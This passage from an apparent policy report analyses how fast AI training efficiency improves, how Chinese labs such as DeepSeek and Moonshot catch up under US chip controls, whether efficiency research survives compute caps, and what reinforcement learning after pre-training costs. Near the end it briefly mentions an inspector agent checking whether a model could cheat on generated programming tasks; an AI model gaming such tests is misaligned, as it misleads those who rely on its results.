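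The MIRI numbers have the same problem. The fall was by a factor of about 30,000 a year at a score of 45 but only 2 a year at 50, where the line ran through only two models. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results because their developers had used so much compute. When the researcher left both out, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. He still thought the method was too sensitive to trust, and noted that later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks. But he agreed that a factor of three a year is too low for catching up.

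### Repeating an old capability is cheaper than reaching a new one

MIRI's estimate covers how fast the compute needed to repeat another lab's results is falling. A frontier developer instead needs to know how much further better methods will take it with the compute it has. On the 2025 scale, better methods alone added about 0.3 units a year, while the best models improved by 0.55. With compute held constant, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken about three and a half years instead of two and a half.

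A lab that follows a leader wastes less on dead ends because it knows that the goal is possible and roughly what kind of method works. It can also often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure model, within seven months of its release and with little public information. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1.

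How quickly costs fall determines how long a lack of compute delays a follower. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor r each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait this long before it can repeat the leader's result:

waiting time in years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

| Fall in compute per year | Wait for a lab with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
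| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which is much closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. That is some evidence for the estimates that catching up is fast, but a lab would also catch up sooner if it put a larger share of its compute into its final training run than the leader does.

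### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented case is the step from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴.

Total fall: 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.4 × 10²⁴ ≈ 6.2 times

Fall per year: 6.2^(12/21) ≈ 2.8 times

If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at almost exactly the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

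But V3 was a better model than GPT-4. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of that winter broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from that time, score 1.77 and 1.81 on the 2025 scale, compared with GPT-4's 1.60. Reaching those scores with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 2.8 to 3.5 times as much compute (e^(0.17 ÷ 0.168) to e^(0.21 ÷ 0.168)). So the total saving was 17- to 22-fold, and the compute needed fell by a factor of five to six a year.

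DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, for which Epoch gives the same compute estimate. It scored 10.7 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.2 points apart on the ECI and 1.05 units apart on the older scale, so the updated V3's lead over GPT-4 is about 0.46 units on the older scale. That gain in capability is equivalent to about 16 times the compute. The total compute saving over the two years since GPT-4 was therefore about 100-fold, or tenfold a year.

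One base model gives a rate of three, five to six, or ten, depending on how much credit it gets for being better than GPT-4. The higher figures rely on the value of k from the Llama models, so their agreement with the published estimate of six isn't independent confirmation. Using the lowest and highest values of k widens the middle estimate of five to six to a range of about five to eight.

### Are the models of 2026 ahead of the trend?

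DeepSeek's efficiency gain from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash was 2.2 times in about five months, equivalent to between six and seven times a year. The true rate is a little lower, because V4.1-Flash has somewhat less knowledge.

Estimates for Kimi K3 fall in a similar range. Benchmark scores give a broader measure of its gain than Moonshot's own figure of 2.5 times, which probably covers only pre-training. K3's preliminary ECI score was 10.4 points above that of K2 Thinking, which came out eight months earlier. With K2 Thinking's methods, that improvement would have taken about 15 times the compute. K3's pre-training took three to nine times as much compute as K2's, depending on how many tokens Moonshot used. That leaves an efficiency gain of 1.6 to 4.6 times in eight months, or two to ten times a year.

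None of these rates is clearly above the trend. CSIS came to the same view of DeepSeek in early 2025, when it wrote that the gains were expected and the surprise was that a Chinese lab had made them. Chinese labs did not improve their methods any faster than others in 2026. If anything made them special that year, it was that they kept pace with the field on far fewer chips.

The critic of the MIRI estimate made a forecast that will help narrow the range. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. He expected some developer to match its score within a year using around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 13 times less, with an 80% range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the forecast came true, it must have been through another model trained with less compute.

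### Efficiency widens access and raises the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can get more performance from the same spending. Both ideas come from a 2020 paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which made the same argument about developers with little training data.

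Both effects follow from the formula for capability. Suppose one lab has ten times the compute of another and both adopt a method that halves the compute needed for any capability. Each lab's capability rises by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12. The gap between them stays at 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, which is a little over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The smaller lab can now do things that only the larger one could do before, and the larger lab can do things that neither could do before. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors in compute will usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and that others will reach them later.

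The difference shrinks if there is a limit to how good a model can usefully get. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a lab with more compute gains nothing on that task and others catch up. An agreement that forbade models above a certain capability would create a similar limit, and if all parties complied, those with fewer chips would slowly catch up.

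The difference grows if a method works better at larger scale. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs were tiny, but if the pattern holds for large models, such a method most helps the country with more chips, wherever the method was invented.

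Pilz and colleagues also assumed at first that everyone gets each new method at the same time. They then relaxed the assumption because large companies hire many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their findings to themselves.

### What Kimi K3 adds

In July 2026, a few days before K3 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though below Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that good judgement lets a small lab build a frontier model with much less compute, though the lab may lack the chips to serve it to many users. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, agreed that Moonshot's research had made up for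 much of its compute shortage, but added that Chinese firms can easily rent chips abroad.

K3 fits the access effect well. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in programming sessions, so Moonshot had matched what American labs could do a few months earlier. K3 also fits the performance effect, since those labs had released stronger models by then and K3 did not take the lead. If it had, it would have been evidence against Pilz and colleagues.

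In April, three months before K3, Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the compute could compete. Its test was whether a given way of saving compute helps them more than it helps their richer rivals. Inventing better methods probably does not, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and richer labs can outbid them for researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the big advances, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

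Epoch thinks copying rivals' methods doesn't favour poorer labs much either, because richer labs can copy the poorer ones too. A lab that learns a rival's method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Distillation is the exception because it mainly helps whichever lab is behind. Epoch guessed that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

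That guess now looks slightly too pessimistic. K3 came close to the frontier, and Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain its results. But Moonshot appears to have had access to more and better chips than people assumed, so the gap it had to make up may have been less than tenfold.

### Do efficient methods defeat chip controls?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity fosters innovation. Engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully, but DeepSeek's engineers had to, so the controls may have sped up China's progress. A further argument is that once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the habit of using them well.

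Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that software erodes any limit based on a chip's specifications. In their example, the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a model with 52 billion active parameters, on Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to be exported legally at the time. Tencent used mixture of experts and 16-bit arithmetic, and it split the model across many chips with open-source software from Microsoft. The H20 also has more memory than the usual H100, so it suits large models better than its speed suggests. Every improvement in such software makes old and weak chips more useful, so the US government has to lower its limits again.

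The opposing case is that efficiency multiplies whatever chips a country has. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) accepts that scarcity encourages efficient methods, but points out that it also limits the experiments labs need to find them. If a shortage of compute produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. CSIS adds that American labs were already working hard on efficiency before the controls, because a cheaper method lets them build a better model for the same money.

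CSIS also objects that the critics compare China with its own past instead of with a China that could buy any chip it wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Because Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, each one it didn't sell to China went to a buyer elsewhere, usually in the United States.

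RAND and CSIS have the better argument about who leads. If scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive, their efficiency should have risen faster than everyone else's, but the 2026 figures show roughly the normal rate. DeepSeek and Tencent also succeeded partly because the early controls were loose. The H800 matched the H100 in processing power, while the H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of an H20, by RAND's figures. Tencent's result shows that such a chip can train a strong model, but not that it can do so cheaply.

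However, Gupta and colleagues have a good point about fixed capabilities. If the worry is that a state might build a model able to help with, say, a biological weapon, it matters little that another country has a better one. If the estimates above are right, controls that leave a country with a tenth of the compute delay such a model by seven months to two years, counted from when someone else first reaches that capability.

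### What a Chinese advantage would look like

Chinese labs would have a real national advantage if they got more capability than American labs from the same compute at the same date, and kept doing so. The formula can be used to check this roughly, because it separates the effect of compute from the effects of methods and data.

The formula puts Moonshot at about three times OpenAI's compute efficiency, based on Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 and adjusted for the three months between their releases. This figure ranges from 1.2 to 4 with other plausible values of k, and it depends on a speculative estimate for GPT-5. The same calculation for GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, puts OpenAI at about 15 times xAI's efficiency. Efficiency therefore differs at least as much between American labs as between an American lab and a Chinese one. Qwen3-235B Thinking's lead over gpt-oss-120b is equivalent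 to about four times the compute, but this is also a comparison of only one pair of models.

Stronger evidence would come from testing models from several labs in each country, all with published compute figures, on questions none of the models had seen. The Chinese models, including those from labs with no access to American models' outputs, would have to do better at most sizes. An outside group could also train models of the same size using each lab's published recipe. Some groups have already done this for Kimi Delta Attention, but only with small models.

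Some apparent advantages only make up for worse equipment. DeepSeek's engineers found a way to work around slow links between chips because their own chips had them. American labs with faster links gain much less from the same technique, so it brings China closer to parity without putting it ahead.

Open publication keeps any lead short. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others describe their methods in detail and release their models. Once a method is public, a richer lab can use it in its next training run, on many more chips. CSIS reports that American firms were adapting DeepSeek's methods within weeks of R1's release, and that they had found some of them earlier without disclosing them. Much less information flows from American labs to Chinese ones. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, so its methods spread mainly through leaks, researchers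 who change jobs, and other labs that have the same idea.

Chinese labs describe their training data in much less detail than their models' designs, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency. A lead in data could therefore last much longer than a lead in design. It would last even longer if the labs stopped publishing, and Epoch noted in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases.

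## Whether efficiency research can continue on few chips

The estimates of algorithmic progress in the last section all come from years when the labs' compute grew fast. Researchers need chips to test new methods, and labs already use more of their research compute for experiments than for final training runs. If better methods depend on those experiments, a compute cap would also slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. But if researchers can find better methods with only a few chips, a capped state would keep getting more out of the chips it has.

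### The compute behind 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute efficiency research takes. Barnett, who works at MIRI, started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described the training in detail. He traced the methods used in them and their predecessors back to the papers that introduced them, and found 36 pre-training innovations, ranging from the Transformer to software for splitting a model across chips.

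For each paper, he estimated the total FLOP by adding up the training compute of every model the researchers trained, including those trained only for comparison. He also calculated the combined peak speed of their chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used eight P100 chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak would do that much work in 28 hours.

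Nine of the 36 innovations need many chips but very few FLOP. Most of them are faster ways to do the same calculation. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers only have to run a few training steps to check the speed, but they may need a large cluster to do it. One method for splitting models across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27 innovations, the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth.

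Barnett then compared the innovations with a cap on the FLOP a developer may use in a given period and a cap on the chips it may own. About half of the innovations took no more FLOP than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival states either.

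Whether research on a method can continue on few chips depends heavily on which half the method falls into. The table shows how long eight H100s running at 40% of peak would take to repeat the experiments in six of the papers.

| Method | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
| FlashAttention (faster calculation of attention) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
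| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance of model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 13 months |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.19 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 19 months |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 4 years |

Much of DeepSeek's saving comes from methods in the more compute-intensive half. Eight H100s could in principle repeat the latent attention experiments in 19 months, if the models fitted into their memory. Under Barnett's example budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month, the same work would take 13 years.

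But these caps are extremely tight. Eight H100s are about three millionths of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China, and the latent attention experiments took less than 5% of the compute used for V3. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP (the FLOP figure excludes innovations that use negligible FLOP). He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the frontier models of 2025.

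### What the count leaves out

Barnett counted only published experiments, and labs can use a lot of compute on ideas that fail, so he treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The innovations may have required less, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. Even if failed experiments raised the compute for every innovation tenfold, 15 of the 36 would still fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with about 20 on the published figures.

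Missing data may matter more for the cap on chips. Barnett could not find the hardware used for 13 innovations, and ten of those 13 are among the twelve innovations that took the most FLOP. The other two of the twelve each needed more than eight H100s.

He also counted only the paper that introduced each method. Other groups often do the compute-heavy work of showing that a method still works in a much larger model, and they may publish it years later or not at all. The catalogue also leaves out all post-training methods and any innovations that closed labs such as OpenAI keep secret.

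### Gains that grow with scale

The count also weights every innovation equally, though some save far more compute than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of these savings. They started with Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

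Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they cut it 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so they overlapped a lot. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76-fold, which is still a tiny fraction of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each:

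loss − lowest possible loss = A ÷ Cᵅ

C is the compute, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the switch to early Transformers would account for a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and data multiplies the saving by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

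This extrapolates to a budget tens of thousands of times larger than their biggest run. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

If they are right, some of the gains that researchers credited to better methods came from bigger budgets, and those gains would stop when budgets stopped growing. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year, far below the usual estimate of 3.

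Evidence from a larger but still modest scale points the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The two results are not directly comparable, because training time also falls when software keeps chips busier, and some of the methods may have come from research on much larger models. Still, the speedup suggests that a country limited to small training runs could continue to make them more efficient.

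Researchers can also discover a method at small scale even if its largest gains come at larger scale. The Transformer is the best example. A cap that froze the size of training runs would prevent developers from getting the additional gains from scale, but they would keep the gains available below the cap.

### When small experiments mislead

A lab limited to small experiments may reject a method that would have worked in a large model. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. The methods they expected to work at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order, gave a combined compute saving of up to 3.5-fold. The methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. They classed mixture of experts and sparse attention, on which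 Chinese labs rely heavily, as needing scale. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it.

The most wasteful known mistake of this kind was about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Developers followed the advice and trained their models on too little text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Its experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer. Later work traced the disagreement to experimental details that affect small models most.

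Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main problem is tuning, the choice of training settings such as how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. In a model with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best result, while in one with 134 million, 28.1% did. They found a reliable relationship between compute and loss when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but not when they tried 4 or 16.

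Trying 256 combinations is feasible because small models take so little compute to train. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used the approach to test where in a Transformer to put the steps that keep numbers in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the same answer with the compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs, although one of their two ways of extrapolating the curves favoured the other design at sizes they had not tested.

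Their approach compares designs trained on the same data, because a lower loss reliably means a more capable model only when the data stays the same. Small experiments are therefore least reliable for improving data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data is behind most recent gains. DeepSeek did test data mixtures for V4.1-Flash in smaller runs, so such experiments have some use, but there is less evidence on how reliable their results are.

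### Researchers in place of chips

A lab with few chips could try to make up for the shortage by hiring more researchers to choose each experiment more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how much a lab shifts from staff to compute when compute becomes relatively cheaper. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if the value is above one, and cannot replace each other at all if it is zero.

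The paper's estimate is 2.58 when it counts all research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when it counts how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model. The paper doesn't settle which version is right, and its data is weak. It has only 27 observations and assumes that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

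Under the second version, a cap on single training runs might speed up research. The cap would stop the largest models from growing, so a lab that kept buying chips could run more full-size experiments each year. Only a limit on the chips themselves would keep experiments scarce.

AI systems now do some of this research too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of expert researchers. They think it is unclear whether the need for experiments would then hold back progress. The limited data suggest that AI systems could not set off runaway progress through better software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they might if researchers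 can extrapolate from small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress could speed up without extra staff or compute if each one-unit rise in capability, measured on the ECI, made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% and rising.

Under a cap on chips, automated researchers would have to share the chips with the experiments they run, a problem human researchers don't have. Automation would therefore probably make efficiency research more dependent on chips and favour the country with more of them.

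### Did scarcity make Chinese labs efficient?

Barnett accepts that a cap might push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop. Supporters of the scarcity argument go further and say the chip shortage made Chinese labs efficient. DeepSeek's history does not support that claim very well.

Heim and Huang argued in ChinaTalk in January 2025 that a lab may need many chips to learn how to use fewer. DeepSeek ran the first cluster of 10,000 A100s in Asia, equal to about 3,200 H100s in peak speed. It reportedly also had 50,000 H800s and could rent more chips from cloud companies. If that report is right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of its H800s, which left plenty for experiments.

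DeepSeek probably did much of its research on mixture-of-experts and latent attention while it could still legally buy H800s, which have the H100's processing power. Chinese firms could buy H800s until October 2023, and DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and latent attention in May 2024.

Many of V3's methods also came from labs that faced no controls. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek developed five of the model's 17 innovations, and he thinks even this overstates its share because developers tend to cite their own work. Industry researchers in the United States and Europe had published on 8-bit training and multi-token prediction before DeepSeek used them. American labs also want to save compute. Meta's researchers worked on the study of how to make small experiments reliable, even though the company buys enormous numbers of chips.

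Heim and Huang also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company needed twice the computing power for the same results, and double that because it used data less efficiently. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had already made DeepSeek more efficient than its rivals.

Scarcity probably influenced what Chinese engineers worked on. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to work around slow links between chips. There is much less evidence that scarcity made engineers discover methods faster.

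### The November 2026 rule

The US rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 is close to a test of whether efficiency research can continue on few chips. It covers data centres outside the United States that provide Chinese companies with advanced American chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, and suppliers need a licence to deliver chips to a data centre above it. VOA reports that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that the government will decide case by case.

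Moonshot is unusually exposed to a loss of foreign computing, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot had released a major model about every six months. One person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, and that chips available in China could not make up for the loss. The person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times. At the old pace, it would have come out around January.

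The forecast is evidence that Moonshot's speed depended on chips as well as on methods. A lab that lost half its compute and changed nothing else would need twice as long for each model. Even if efficiency improved at the pace Moonshot reported between K2 and K3, 2.5 times in a year, better methods would take about nine months to make up for the loss.

It shows much less about whether Moonshot could keep finding better methods. A data centre just below the threshold, with its chips running at 40% of peak, could repeat DeepSeek's latent attention experiments in six days. The same data centre would need about 13 months to pre-train K3, even if Moonshot used only as many tokens as it did for K2. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than the kind of experiments Barnett counted.

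The forecast comes from one anonymous person and depends on a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and some operators may get licences. American safeguards against distillation have also reportedly slowed Moonshot, as they did Z.ai's GLM-5.5, so a late K4 would not show which restriction caused the delay.

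Other labs may fare differently. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the next Qwen models are training on the company's own chips. At least at first, moving to new chips takes engineers' time that could have gone into better methods.

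A better test will be how efficiently Moonshot trains K4. If the company loses its foreign chips and still reports a yearly efficiency gain near 2.5 times, efficiency research can continue despite a large cut in compute, at least for a lab that has already learned a great deal using more chips. A much smaller gain would suggest that a cap slows research too, though the change of hardware could also be the cause.

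## Reinforcement learning after pre-training as a cheap source of capability

Barnett's catalogue of methods covers only pre-training. A lab can also run reinforcement learning (RL) on an existing base model for a fraction of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for R1 in its 2025 paper in *Nature*, and MiniMax reported about $535,000 for M1, using 512 H800s. If these figures are typical, a state under a compute cap could add a lot of capability with very few chips. But the figures cover only part of the compute used to develop the two models, and labs have scaled up RL a great deal since.

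### One round of training

One round of RL has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker scores every attempt, for example by running tests on a program or comparing an answer with the correct one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts that scored above average and less likely to produce the others.

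Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek developed and used for R1, compares each of a model's attempts at a problem with the average of those attempts. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The original version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores and limits how much one update can change the model.

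If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, so most of the compute spent on that problem is wasted. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Labs therefore try to choose tasks the model solves only some of the time.

Many useful tasks, such as writing a good report, have no answer that software can check. For these, DeepSeek had V4 grade attempts against written criteria and also used RL to improve V4's grading. The grading takes additional inference.

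### Where the compute goes

Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the lab trains once on every attempt, generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. But it usually takes most of the chip time, because the chip has to fetch parameters and cached text from memory for each new token and its calculating units sit idle meanwhile. Suppose a chip reaches 5% of its peak while generating and 35% while learning:

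Generating: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time

Learning: 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17 units of time

Generation would then take 70% of the time. The 5% is an assumption, and none of the Chinese labs seems to have published the real split. Lambert's remark that generating attempts takes most of the compute probably refers to chip time.

Some attempts also take much longer than others, so chips can sit idle while the last few finish. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's engineers kept many attempts running at once and paused them whenever enough had finished for an update. The unfinished attempts then continued with the updated model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, as a result, short attempts dominate the early updates because they finish first, and some attempts contain text written by older versions of the model. The engineers threw out some of the short attempts and excluded the most outdated text from training,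 so some of the generated tokens went unused.

Reinforcement learning suits a lab with few chips because it can run whenever chips are free. A more urgent job can interrupt any job on DeepSeek's cluster. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the software therefore records every token as the model generates it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. Restarting from scratch would waste compute and teach the model to write shorter answers, since short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

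### The published costs of R1 and M1

At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. MiniMax's $535,000 pays for about 268,000 chip-hours, or 22 days on its 512 chips.

Both labs started from a model they had already pre-trained. The published cost of R1's post-training was about 5% of the $5.576 million for V3, its base model, but this is little guide to how much compute a lab needs to work out a good RL recipe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how RL results improve with compute. That is 2.7 times the hours implied by R1's published cost, although the chips may differ.

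The published cost is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's compute estimates, which imply that R1 took about 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than V3. R1's 147,000 chip hours would have delivered only 0.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips had run constantly at their 16-bit peak, and 0.18 × 10²⁴ at the 35% of peak that V3's pre-training reached. Either Epoch's estimate is too high or the published cost leaves out part of the post-training.

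### Specialists, synthetic tasks and simulated computers

For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the same base model in areas such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples and then through RL with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate versions for short and long reasoning by penalising length to different degrees.

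DeepSeek then merged more than ten of these models into one through on-policy distillation, the newer variant of distillation in which the teacher evaluates the student's own outputs. The specialist for each subject supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. This entirely replaced the single RL stage, mixing all the subjects, that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

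For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept the same training methods but changed the tasks. It writes that improvements in the scale, variety and checkability of these tasks "account for essentially all of the observed gains". For programming, one AI agent finds a public software project that can run in isolation, chooses a starting point and designs a task with tests. A second agent builds the working environment. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector agent checks whether it is fair and whether a model could cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trained the model to write better tasks, scoring it on their difficulty and correctness.

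V4-Pro has the slightly better base model, but after post-training V4.1-Flash is far ahead on agent tasks in DeepSeek's own tests. This is strong evidence that post-training can add a lot of capability.

| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 62.7% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work on a command line) | 11.8% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
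| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (scientific agent tasks) | 12.4% | 31.2% | 51.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 92.4% | 90.9% | 93.4% |

V4.1-Flash did not gain on questions that depend mostly on knowledge. It trails V4-Pro slightly on GPQA and scores 39.1% to V4-Pro's 42.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. RL seems to improve what a model can do with its knowledge much more than it adds knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because V4.1-Flash's base model was already a little better at programming.

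Agents practise in sandboxes, which are simulated computers where they can run programs without damaging anything else. DeepSeek ran hundreds of thousands of these at once for V4 and millions for V4.1-Flash. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, and DeepSeek fits more than 2,500 on one machine, so a million of them need about 400 machines and no AI chips.

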